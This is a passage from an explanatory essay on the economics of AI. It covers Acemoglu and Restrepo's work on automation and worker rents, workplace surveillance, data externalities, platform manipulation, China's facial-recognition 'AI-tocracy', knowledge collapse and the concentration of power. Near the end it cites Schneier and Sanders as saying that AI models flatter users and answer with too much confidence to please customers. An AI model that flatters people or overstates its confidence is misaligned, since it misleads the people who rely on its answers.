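| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

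In manufacturing after 1987, displacement was stronger still, at about 1.1 percent a year, or roughly 30 percent over the whole period.

These figures support the claim that the balance has turned against workers, but slower productivity growth mattered more. Growth of the wage bill slowed by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Slower productivity growth accounts for almost 0.9 points of that, and the changed balance between displacement and new tasks for only about a third of a point. So-so automation could be behind both, since it displaces workers and adds little to productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo offer this as one possibility among several and say they lack complete answers. They also consider that research on automation may have reached diminishing returns, and that workers may lack the skills new technologies require.

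Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these changes in tasks indirectly. They calculated how much each industry's labor share should have changed because of wages and the cost of capital, and attributed the rest to changes in tasks. They counted an unexplained fall over five years as displacement and an unexplained rise as new tasks. They acknowledge that the method could therefore count other changes as automation, such as higher markups or employers' greater power to hold down pay. Some evidence supports the method. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs shifted further against labor, and industries with more new job titles shifted toward it. Offshoring was also associated with a shift against labor, but it affected a different set of industries.

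### When profitable automation is wasteful

So-so automation need not be inefficient. A $19 machine that replaces a $20 worker saves a dollar's worth of resources, even if the worker ends up worse off. Firms automate too much when they gain from it but society as a whole loses, which can happen when workers earn rents.

In a simple example, a worker earns $25 an hour and could earn $18 in the next best job. A machine can do the same work for $22 an hour, so the firm replaces the worker and gains $3. The worker moves to the other job and loses $7, so together they are $4 an hour worse off. This loss arises because the economy spends $22 on a machine to free a person whose work elsewhere is worth $18.

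Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, prove a general version of this result. Automation is wasteful when

wage in the job > cost of the machine > value of the worker's time elsewhere,

which here is 25 > 22 > 18. If the machine cost $15 instead, the firm would gain $10 and the worker would still lose $7, for a net gain of $3. That would be bad for the worker but good for the economy. Rent dissipation is their name for the loss of jobs that pay rents.

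Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that an economy becomes less efficient when automation eliminates jobs with inflated wages. A firm that must pay $25 hires another worker only if that worker adds at least $25 of output, so it employs too few people even before it automates. Automation then moves more people from jobs where they add $25 to jobs where they add $18.

All of this depends on why the wage is $25. If the extra $7 compensates the worker for danger, the worker loses nothing by leaving and the machine saves society $3. If the worker has a rare skill for which other employers would also pay $25, there is no rent. The rents in the theory come from bargaining, licensing rules, social norms or efficiency wages, which employers set above the going rate so that people work hard and stay.

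The worker could offer to stay for $21. The firm would then save $4 instead of $3, and the worker would earn $3 more than in the other job. If workers and firms could always make such deals, wasteful automation wouldn't occur, although the worker would still lose more than half of the rent because of the threat of being replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo rule out these deals by treating rents as fixed, and they acknowledge that their result fails if workers and firms bargain efficiently. But firms and workers may often be unable to do so. A national union contract may forbid a local pay cut, and an employer who pays $25 to get careful work may get careless work for $21. The theory requires only that such obstacles keep rents from adjusting fully.

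### Other reasons firms may automate too much

Conflict with unions gives managers another reason to automate. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers may want to depend less on union members, bargain from a stronger position and perhaps eventually get rid of the union. Such a manager might buy a machine that costs more than the worker does today if it keeps later wage demands down. He or she would also avoid even a very productive tool if it made staff harder to replace.

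The companies that develop AI also have reasons to favor automation. The leading ones have built their expertise and sales around automation software for large businesses, and a tool that helps workers do more might compete with products they already sell. Start-ups that build on these companies' platforms, or hope to sell their technology to them, have similar incentives. Automation products are also ready to sell now, while the alternatives may take years of investment.

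Acemoglu and colleagues also think the ideal of AGI influences what researchers work on and what funders support. It may influence customers too. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to buy tools for employees it thinks it will soon no longer need. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo cited Tesla's very costly attempt to automate everything as an example of enthusiasm going too far. They also blamed the American tax code for favoring equipment over employees.

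The evidence for these causes is much thinner than the evidence on rents. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the tools they favor may not be technically feasible yet or may be less profitable, and that workers may resist tools that require them to learn new skills. They also say the market might correct the problem in the longer run, since someone could profit from building tools that others have neglected. Path dependence may explain why this hasn't happened yet, but it doesn't rule out a later correction.

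### Measuring who lost tasks to machines

Data on rents come from two studies of American wages between 1980 and 2016. "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" (2022) examined how automation changed the pay of different groups, and "Automation and Rent Dissipation" added worker rents to the same framework. It divides the workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States, then compares each group's hourly wages in the 1980 census with those in surveys from 2015 to 2017.

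The main variable is task displacement, the share of a group's tasks that machines took over. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe it, so they built it from three pieces of information:

- how much of the group worked in each of 49 industries in 1980
- how much more likely its members were than others in that industry to hold routine jobs
- how far automation had reduced the industry's labor share.

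They estimated how much the spread of industrial robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery reduced the labor share in each industry. Together, these technologies explain about half of the differences between industries in how the labor share changed. Suppose half of a group worked in an industry where automation reduced the labor share by 20 percent, and those workers were 1.5 times as likely as their colleagues to do routine work. If the other half worked where nothing was automated, the group's displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20 percent, or 15 percent, before adjustments for cost savings and rents.

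By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the 1980 wage distribution lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few. Where displacement was 10 percentage points higher, wages fell by about 24 percent relative to other groups, or about 20 percent after controls for gender, education, manufacturing employment and how different industries fared. Displacement accounts for 66 percent of the differences in wage growth without these controls and 53 percent with them. Both figures fit Acemoglu's statement about the 2022 study, in the Robohub article, that a "single one variable" explained 50 to 70 percent of the changes in inequality between groups.

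The estimates come from comparing groups of workers who were more and less exposed to automation. Two groups with the same education can differ in exposure because one worked in industries that automated more, or did more of the routine work there. The wage gap between them can be attributed to automation only if nothing else reduced the pay of the exposed groups in the same pattern. The method also assumes that machines took over only routine tasks, and that within an industry they displaced every group from routine work at the same rate.

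A comparison of this kind shows which groups fell behind others, but not whether automation made people poorer in absolute terms, because it misses any benefit that reached every group alike. The study relies on a model of the whole economy to estimate the absolute effect.

### Evidence that well-paid jobs went first

If firms automate jobs that pay rents, the lowest-paid members of an exposed group should lose only what the whole group loses through weaker demand, because they earn no rents. People further up should lose their rents as well. At the very top, some jobs may be impossible to automate, and pay there should fall no more than at the bottom.

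Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for every 10 points of displacement, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group's wage distribution and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the fall was again close to 16 percent. In their main estimate, an exposed group's wages fell 15.3 percent through lower demand and another 3.7 percent through lost rents. This implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37 percent more than the group's members earned on average elsewhere. The figure dropped to 28 percent when they used a 1977 survey of job quality to remove pay differences that might compensate for bad working conditions.

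They also checked whether people had moved out of jobs that seem to pay rents. Ranking jobs by how much each paid similar workers in 1980 gave a rate of 39 percent, and ranking them by how much people's pay dropped after losing such a job gave 20 percent. They also used quit rates, which help separate rents from compensation for unpleasant work because people rarely leave a job that is a good deal. Exposed groups had moved into jobs that people quit more often, which implied rates of about 28 and 45 percent. They settled on 35 percent.

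A simplified version of the wage equation shows how the pieces fit together:

change in a group's pay = (1/λ) × growth of output − (1/λ) × δ − ρ × δ,

where δ is the share of its tasks that the group lost, ρ is the extra pay in those tasks, and λ measures how easily producers can substitute one task for another. The study sets λ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.35. A group that lost 10 percent of its tasks would then lose about 20 percent through displacement and 3.5 percent through rents, before any benefit from higher output. In the full model, displaced workers compete for other people's tasks, which spreads about 60 percent of the displacement loss to other groups. Nobody shares the loss of rents with them.

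By this estimate, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, with 42 percentage points coming from weaker demand for the exposed groups and 10 from lost rents. Automation lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by an estimated 8 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if there had been no rents to lose. Their real wages actually fell by 6.5 percent.

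### How little productivity rose

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used, by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that rent dissipation offset 2.7 percentage points of this gain. Actual productivity rose by about 30 percent over the period, so nearly all of the growth came from other technologies. They also estimate that automation raised the average real wage by 0.5 percent over those 36 years, and would have raised it by 4.5 percent without rent dissipation.

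This is where their range of 60 to 90 percent for the offset productivity gains comes from, and it depends heavily on two numbers. If one leaves out competition between groups, their equations imply that

share of the savings lost ≈ *r* / ((1 + *r*) × *c*),

where *r* is the extra pay in automated jobs and *c* is the cost saving on an automated task. With *r* at 35 percent and *c* at 30 percent, the result is 86 percent, close to the 90 percent in the full model. With *r* at 20 percent it is 56 percent, close to their lower figure of 60. If *r* were 50 percent, automation would have reduced productivity.

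Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate *r* in several ways, but they take their value for *c*, 30 percent, from earlier research on industrial robots in manufacturing. They apply it to every industry because they lack data on other technologies. If software saved 50 percent on each task, only about half of the gain would disappear, while if it saved 20 percent, the economy would have lost from automation. The evidence that automation moved people out of good jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did almost nothing for productivity.

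### Disputes over the cause

Automation is one of several explanations for the rise in American wage inequality. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have emphasized another, that demand for educated workers grew faster than their supply. The comparison of groups partly addresses this because it controls for education, and wages were still lower where exposure to automation was higher. Under Goldin and Katz's explanation, inequality should also have risen within groups as well as between them, but pay within the exposed groups became more equal.

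Weaker unions are a more serious rival explanation, because they too would hurt people whose jobs paid rents. In 2020 Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers documented a decline in worker rents, which they attributed to workers' loss of bargaining power. If that explained the whole loss, people should mainly have earned less in the jobs they already had. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead find people moving into different jobs. Their test holds the rent in each job fixed, so pay cuts within jobs can't produce this result. But employers may find it easier to automate once a union is weak, which would make it hard to tell which of the two caused the loss.

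Imports could also have closed factories that paid well. The controls for manufacturing and for each industry's growth should remove some of that effect, though probably not all.

The newer study also does not independently confirm the older one, because the same two economists wrote both and used nearly the same groups, data and measure of exposure. They now think the 2022 model exaggerated the effect of ordinary displacement. The model assumed competitive labor markets, so it probably attributed some of the loss of rents to displacement.

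### From robots and older software to AI

Both studies end in 2016 and identify exposed workers by their routine jobs. That was reasonable for robots and conventional software, which follow fixed rules. AI learns from examples and can take on work that calls for judgment, as Acemoglu and colleagues stress. It may therefore displace programmers, translators and analysts, including many people with postgraduate degrees, a group that had very little exposure before 2016. If so, AI could reduce the labor share while narrowing the wage gap between more- and less-educated workers, a combination that the experience of 1980 to 2016 would not suggest.

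The cost savings may also differ. Where AI does a task well, it can cost a tiny fraction of a professional's wage, which puts it much closer to the $5 machine than to the $19 one. Where someone has to check its work and fix its mistakes, paying that person may use up most of the saving. In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that several uses of AI might be so-so because firms were applying it to tasks that were still hard for machines. That was more than three years before ChatGPT, and considerably fewer tasks are hard for machines now.

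The argument about rents applies better to AI, since a firm saves more by automating an overpaid task whatever technology it uses. Acemoglu and Restrepo found suggestive evidence that rent dissipation weakened over the period they studied. That makes sense if firms automated the jobs with the highest rents first and had fewer of them left. AI could let firms automate more such jobs in professions that older software barely affected. But some of the rents in medicine and law come from licensing rules, which may also prevent firms from automating the work.

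## Surveillance, data collection and the control of information

A firm can recover the rents that well-paid workers earn by monitoring them more closely, as well as by replacing them. Acemoglu described such monitoring in *Harms of AI* as one of several harms, in which employers gain control over workers, online platforms over users, and states over citizens. The evidence is uneven. Economists have measured how Chinese authorities use facial recognition, but the case against platforms consists mainly of mathematical models, and the case against employers rests on a theory of pay and some reporting.

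### Employers and workers

Many employers pay more than the going rate because they can't see how carefully people work. Workers who earn such a premium have something to lose if the boss catches them slacking. In a simple version of this theory, careful work costs the worker an effort worth *e* dollars an hour, *q* is the chance that the employer notices slacking, and anyone who loses the job takes the next best one. People work carefully as long as

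wage − next best wage ≥ *e*/*q*.

Suppose *e* is $1 and the next best job pays $18 an hour. If the employer notices slacking one time in five, the firm must pay $23. If cameras and software raise the chance to one in two, $20 is enough. If this monitoring costs $2 an hour, the firm gains $1 an hour and the worker loses $3, a combined loss of $2. The monitoring adds no output, because the worker was already careful without it.

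In a short version of his essay for VoxEU, Acemoglu calls monitoring for this purpose socially inefficient because, at the margin, it costs money and only moves income from one group to another. His conclusion depends on output staying the same, but cameras that stop theft or unsafe work create value. The cameras in the example also cut the firm's cost for an hour of labor from $23 to $22, so it might hire a few more people. The theory gives a reason to expect too much monitoring where workers earn rents, but it isn't enough to establish whether a particular system is wasteful.

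Acemoglu and colleagues describe aggressive surveillance as far more pernicious than automation and write that hundreds of AI-based systems for it now exist. Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-center contractors, has used AI in Colombia to analyze live video and sound from cameras in employees' homes. The software logs employees as "idle" if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends their manager a screenshot if it detects them eating at the desk or looking at a phone. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app. The three economists think the app is "apparently designed" for central control, but they guess that a tool meant to support workers could use much the same technology.

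These cases establish that intrusive monitoring exists, but there is much less evidence about its effects. The paper cites a 2023 publication of the American Psychological Association on monitored workers' self-reported mental health and a 2018 undercover report about warehouse workers who skipped bathroom breaks to keep their jobs. Heavily monitored jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, so some of the distress may come from the work itself. The economists also argue that managers who can enforce compliance have less need to motivate people through generosity, but in this discussion they don't estimate how monitoring affects pay or output. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare wages in similar workplaces before and after they installed cameras.

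*Between Dystopia and Utopia*, a reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review, criticizes the debate over automation for neglecting low-wage workers who already live with surveillance, algorithmic assessment and strict control of their time. It also asks who negotiates the terms on which teachers or factory workers will "collaborate" with AI, since employers mostly present new systems as an ultimatum. This is a fair criticism of any account that judges a tool only by its design.

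### Platforms and users

Online platforms can learn about people who have told them nothing. A user's contact list reveals information about their friends, and a purchase history reveals something about others of the same age and background. Economists call this a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how it affects the price of data.

They define leaked information as the amount by which data reduces the platform's error in guessing what a user is like (technically, the fall in the mean squared error). A user who values privacy at *v* per unit of leaked information will share data for any price above

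*v* × (information leaked if the user shares − information leaked anyway).

The second term in the brackets causes the problem. Suppose complete information about either of two users, Ana and Ben, is worth 1 to the platform. Ana values her privacy at 0.5 and Ben values his at 3. They are so similar that data from one reveals 90 percent of what the platform could learn about the other.

Ana sells her data because the platform values it more than she values her privacy. From her data, the platform also learns 90 percent of what there is to know about Ben. Refusing to share would protect only the remaining 10 percent, so Ben accepts a payment of 0.3. But once Ben shares, refusing would protect only 10 percent of Ana's privacy too, so the platform needs to pay her only 0.05.

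| | Effect of leaked information | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Ben | −3.00 | +0.30 | −2.70 |
| Platform | +2.00 | −0.35 | +1.65 |
| Total | −1.50 | 0 | −1.50 |

Closing this market would return everyone to zero, an overall gain of 1.5. If Ben valued his privacy at 1.2 instead of 3, the total would be positive and closing the market would do more harm than good. The damage is large only when people who care a lot about privacy resemble people who care little. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the market outcome would be efficient if everyone placed the same low value on privacy, or the same sufficiently high value.

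People may accept a low price for their data whether or not they value privacy highly. In the example, Ben accepts a tenth of what his privacy is worth to him, and he isn't making a mistake. Economists therefore can't conclude, as they often have, that people who willingly give their data away don't value privacy much. For the same reason, nobody can tell from these prices whether the actual losses of privacy exceed the benefits, which limits the model as a criticism of real platforms.

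The externality also explains why consent protects people poorly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Ana validly agreed to the collection of her data, but the harm to Ben comes from what the platform infers. Measures that could help Ben include a ban on certain inferences, limits on how much revealing data a company may keep, and differential privacy, a mathematical technique that bounds how much any query can reveal about one person.

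In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), other people's data can also help consumers learn about their own tastes. In one case, everybody's impression of a product contains the same error. The seller learns nothing about a given consumer's taste from other people's impressions, but that consumer can use them to correct their own impression. The externality is positive in this case, but negative when consumers learn nothing from one another and the data only helps the seller. Many real services, such as restaurant ratings and traffic maps, probably have both effects.

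In *Too Much Data*, more competition does not solve the problem and may make it worse. A rival platform that buys Ana's data learns about Ben just as the first one did. Acemoglu also doubts that antitrust would be enough, since a larger number of technology companies might all have the same business model. In theory, taxing each person's data sales at a different rate could restore the best outcome, but he and his co-authors call such taxes impractical. They suggest that an intermediary could transform Ana's data to remove whatever it reveals about Ben before the platform sees it. This differs from anonymization, which would hide Ana's identity.

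Platforms can also use what they know about their customers to charge each one a different price and keep more of the gain from each sale. Acemoglu adds that this may weaken competition for everyone. Once a company can tailor prices to its core customers, rivals have less hope of winning them and less reason to keep their own prices low.

### Behavioral manipulation

Acemoglu considers manipulation a worse danger than high prices. People who understand exactly what a company knows about them are hard to manipulate, but few users have that understanding. His examples include the retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products, and companies that estimate "prime vulnerability moments" for selling things people buy on impulse. He also says that YouTube and Facebook may use their algorithms to favor content that particular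 groups find addictive, because the companies earn more from advertising when users stay longer. This is one reason he and Johnson are interested in taxing digital advertising.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), by the same economists as *Too Much Data*, turns this worry into another theory. A platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better at first than they are. AI lets the platform predict which products will seem glossy to this user, who can't tell them from good ones.

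If a bad product's gloss, meaning its misleading initial appeal, wears off quickly, the user soon abandons it. The platform then earns more by recommending good products, and its data benefits both the platform and the user. If the gloss lasts, the platform can keep selling bad products at a profit, and the user is worse off. A larger range of products makes this worse because it gives the platform more glossy, low-quality products to choose from.

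The model therefore gives a condition that determines whether the same data helps or harms people. Target's advertisements are evidence of good prediction, but we can't learn from them whether customers regretted what they bought. Finding out which case applies to a real platform would require following its users long enough to see whether they change their minds.

### States and citizens

Facial recognition in China offers much better data. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether the government's purchases in turn help AI companies innovate. According to MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Martin Beraja was then at MIT, Andrew Kao and David Yang were at Harvard, and Noam Yuchtman was at the London School of Economics. None of the Stone Center's three directors took part, so the study gives fairly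 independent support to one of Acemoglu's concerns.

The four economists used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The economists combined these records with official software registrations, which listed what each of 7,837 companies produced.

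They first compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time, while allowing for nationwide changes from quarter to quarter. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. But a third factor, such as rapid local growth, might cause both, so the economists also looked at unrest they could predict from the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain influenced whether unrest broke out. The weather is unlikely to affect police purchases except through unrest.

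To test the technology, they checked if weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect on unrest where police had already bought more AI. They then tracked companies' software output before and after a first security contract from a place with recent unrest. The table gives the main estimates. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much something typically varies.

| What they estimated | Result |
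|---|---|
| Purchases of facial recognition after 1 SD more unrest | 0.20 SD higher, or 0.35–0.38 SD using the weather |
| Purchases of surveillance cameras after 1 SD more unrest | 0.42–0.44 SD higher, or 0.56–0.60 SD using the weather |
| Effect of unrest-prone weather where police had 1 SD more AI | About one-quarter smaller |
| The same, for AI and cameras combined | About half as large |
| A company's new software in the two years after a contract | About 10 more products (49 percent), 5 of them commercial |
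| Chance that the company starts to export | About three times as high |

The finding that police respond to unrest is the best supported of these findings, although the response is smaller than it may sound. Based on the study's averages, one standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events in a quarter, and it was followed by roughly 0.7 more police contracts. The higher, weather-based figure comes from a procedure that splits the data at random. The median over 100 splits was 0.24, so an estimate close to the lower figure is probably safer.

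The finding that AI suppresses unrest is less precise. In the simplest version, it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, though it passes when the economists allow for differences in population. It is more credible because AI systems that public banks, hospitals and schools bought had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did cameras without AI. However, the data come from news reports, so if better surveillance also discouraged people from reporting protests, some of the apparent drop in unrest would be a drop in reporting. Censorship is a less likely explanation because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically sensitive they are.

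Companies that won security contracts had not been producing software faster than others beforehand. They also produced about 10 more products than companies with contracts from other public bodies in the same places. That difference falls to 4 and is no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis that controls for the size of the company and the contract. The economists reply that a bigger contract is part of how the government helps a company, so controlling for its size removes some of the effect they want to measure.

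They call this cycle "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases of AI fund further innovation. This challenges the common view, which Acemoglu's own work on institutions has helped to establish, that autocracies are bad at innovation because rulers fear change and may seize what inventors earn. At least in this industry, spending on repression seems to have supported innovation. Still, the economists don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression. They also point out that DARPA, the American military's research agency, has helped to create commercial technologies, including the internet, so a state and its innovators can support each other in a democracy too.

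### Personal advice and shared knowledge

AI could also reduce a society's knowledge even if no one tries to control information. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge about stocks and bonds, and specific knowledge about his or her own income, plans and tolerance for risk. Each kind is more useful when the person has more of the other.

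They also assume that people acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort, and that this effort adds a little to the general stock. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix one system. If the programmer then posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programming questions, most of the benefit goes to strangers. When AI agents give people the specific answer, fewer of them make the effort, and less is added to the general stock.

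General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes. As a rough illustration, suppose a community has 100 units of useful knowledge and a tenth of it goes out of date each year. Its members must add 10 units a year to keep the stock constant. If AI advice lowers their contributions to 8 a year and they stay at that level, the stock will shrink to 80 and level off. In the model, however, people may contribute even less as the stock shrinks, because learning is less useful when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. This shrinks the stock further. If it drops below a critical level, the decline continues until no general knowledge is left and the personalized advice is useless, however accurate it is.

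Shared knowledge collapses only if the AI's advice is more accurate than a certain threshold and people respond by sharply cutting their own effort. In professions with compulsory training, for instance, AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. The model implies that welfare is highest at some intermediate level of accuracy, beyond which the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

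All of this is theory, though the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence. The decline fits the first half of the mechanism, in which people stop contributing, but it doesn't show whether people now know less or whether the community is near a tipping point.

Critics have mostly attacked the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. It also disputes the fixed division between two kinds of knowledge, notes that people have long raised similar alarms about human thinking, and rejects the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. This last objection looks serious, since Acemoglu himself has praised AI models' work in mathematics.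 The MIT Stone Center replies that new knowledge from AI makes collapse less likely, but that the public stock of knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very large. The size of that contribution is now perhaps the main question about the model.

Another problem, which Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that each generation in the model consists of identical people who all choose the same effort, with no older generation living alongside them. In real communities, some people learn because they enjoy it, and older people pass on what they know. Robbins thinks including them would change the paper's main results about stability. They would probably keep knowledge from vanishing altogether, though it could still decline a great deal.

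In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer accepts the mechanism but thinks the danger is greater than the model implies. He argues that financial markets reward companies for making people's behavior predictable, which gives companies a reason to discourage independent thought. He wants institutions that share knowledge widely while collecting little personal data. His argument links the knowledge model to the data externality, but he offers it as a conjecture and doesn't measure the incentive.

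The model's own remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild the stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government telling patients that their medical advice must stay worse than it could be. Both sides agree on a milder alternative, improving how people pool what they learn, for example through public forums and open repositories. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

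The effects of pooling information may depend on whether one AI system does it or several. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence them. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting the researchers consider. Replacing these specialized systems with a single global one leaves people with a less accurate view of at least one subject, though they may learn more about others.

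## How control over technology and political power reinforce each other

The owner of an AI system that everyone learns from would gain political influence as well as customers. Acemoglu thinks people who control AI can use this influence to keep that control. Control brings them profits and prestige, which give them influence over policy and public opinion. Workers and voters who have become poorer and less organized resist less, so AI keeps developing in the direction its owners prefer, which adds to their profits and prestige. If this cycle is strong enough, it leads to power concentration, a shift of economic, political or coercive power to a few people, firms or states.

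The loop could also be weak. Suppose good luck raises a company's profits by 10 percent, and a fraction *g* of any gain comes back as a further gain each time the effect goes around the loop. Profits then rise by a total of

10 / (1 − *g*) percent.

If each of the four links passes on half of the effect, *g* is about 0.06 and the total is 10.7 percent. If each passes on nine-tenths, *g* is about 0.66 and the total is 29 percent. Nobody has measured *g*, so we could not predict how far power will concentrate even if we had evidence that every link exists.

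### Four kinds of power

"Power" means several things in this argument. Market power lets a company charge well above its costs or keep rivals out. The power to persuade lets people influence what others hear and want. Acemoglu (2023) warned in testimony to the US Senate that AI changes who controls information, which directly affects political behavior. Coercive power lets a state compel people by law or force. Companies can sell governments tools for coercion, as facial-recognition firms do in China, but they have no authority to coerce people themselves.

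A very rich company may have little defense against a government. Investors valued the AI company Anthropic at about a trillion dollars in the summer of 2026. In June of that year, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

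Workers' bargaining power depends on how much employers need them, and workers can lose it even if no company gains market power. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites news reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. A company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, so these reports are weak evidence of what AI can do. But workers who believe software could replace them will probably ask for less, whether or not they are right.

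### Evidence for the links

In an interview, Acemoglu complained of an "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly but gave no figures (Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, 2026). The economist Tyler Cowen challenged him a few weeks later (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). Many large American companies already use open-source models, often Chinese ones, which by some estimates are only nine months behind the best proprietary models. Cowen therefore considers AI an extraordinarily competitive market and expects users to receive most of the gains, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

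Acemoglu gave that outcome a probability of about 30 percent, a number he said he was making up. He argued that the leading companies' valuations and investments make sense only if a few winners will take most of the market, but investors might also pay a great deal for companies in a huge but competitive market. Acemoglu added that if models become easy to copy, the profits may go to chip suppliers such as Nvidia or to companies that build applications. If they go to chip suppliers, they will still be concentrated, but in a different part of the industry.

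Ibrahim Ozturk's *The Economist versus Acemoglu* cites an OECD assessment that lists structural reasons to expect concentration: access to computing power, data and specialized skills, and the advantages of moving first and of owning several stages of production. These factors push toward concentration but don't measure how much of it exists.

The evidence that wealth buys political influence is better, though it is not specific to AI. Ozturk cites the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that American policy responds far more to affluent citizens than to people on middle or lower incomes. The AI companies have had less success with public opinion. Schneier and Sanders write in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that Americans say by a wide margin that AI is moving too fast and will harm society. Anxiety about AI and opposition to data centers also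 became major issues in the 2026 midterm campaign. Acemoglu's claim about persuasion is narrower. He says people accept what the companies offer "because we haven't articulated a reasonable alternative." This could be true of people who dislike where AI is going but use it every day.

The most doubtful link is the claim that weaker workers will resist less. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American communities exposed to Chinese imports suffered lasting losses of jobs and wages, and later connected this exposure with political polarization. Voters there had lost bargaining power but did not become passive. Acemoglu himself warns that if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates couldn't find work, there might be a revolution.

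Ozturk, drawing on the economist Dani Rodrik, argues that economic shocks create resentment, but politicians influence whether people blame corporations or other targets, such as migrants. If people blame migrants, AI companies may face little organized opposition even in a very turbulent country. But the loop then depends on what politicians do, and another politician could direct the same anger at the companies.

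Schneier and Sanders offer some evidence for the last link, from control to the direction of technology. Developers have made AI models better at using the web and email, but the models still flatter users and answer too confidently, which they attribute to the developers' choice to please customers. Other institutions have produced different kinds of models. Swiss public bodies trained Apertus on properly licensed data, using public computers and hydropower, and Chinese developers give away smaller and more efficient models. So the people who fund and control AI influence what it becomes, but American companies haven't prevented others from taking a different direction.

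### Competing firms that all replace workers

Concentration of power and a bad direction for technology are separate problems, because either can occur without the other. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry in which competition makes excessive automation worse. In their model, a firm that replaces workers saves on wages, but the laid-off workers buy less, and most of the lost sales are at other firms.

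With the illustrative ratios in their paper and a wage of $20 an hour, AI does an hour of work for $6 and saves the firm $14. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $14 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $7 in sales. If there are *N* equal firms, the one that automates bears only $7/*N* of this loss. Suppose also that automation gets harder as it spreads, so that when a firm has automated a share *a* of its jobs, the next one costs an extra $28 × *a*. The firm then stops at

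*a* = (14 − 7/*N*) / 28.

The firms' combined profit would be highest if each bore the full $7, which gives a share of 25 percent.

| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Change in profit per hour, for each original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | +$0.88 |
| 2 | 37.5% | +$0.66 |
| 10 | 47.5% | +$0.17 |
| Very many | 50% | $0 |

With very many firms, half the workers lose their jobs and the owners gain nothing. Firms automate this much even if they foresee the result, because it is each firm's most profitable choice whatever the others do. Cheaper AI gives them a stronger incentive to automate.

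The model is less favorable to monopoly than the table suggests. If workers spent 2 percent of their income on the industry's products instead of half, a monopolist would automate 49 percent of the jobs. A single company has a strong reason to limit automation only if its own workers are a large part of its market, which is rarely true outside a model of the whole economy. Its motive is to protect its sales, and the technology it uses is still designed to replace people.

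### A monopolist whose tools help workers

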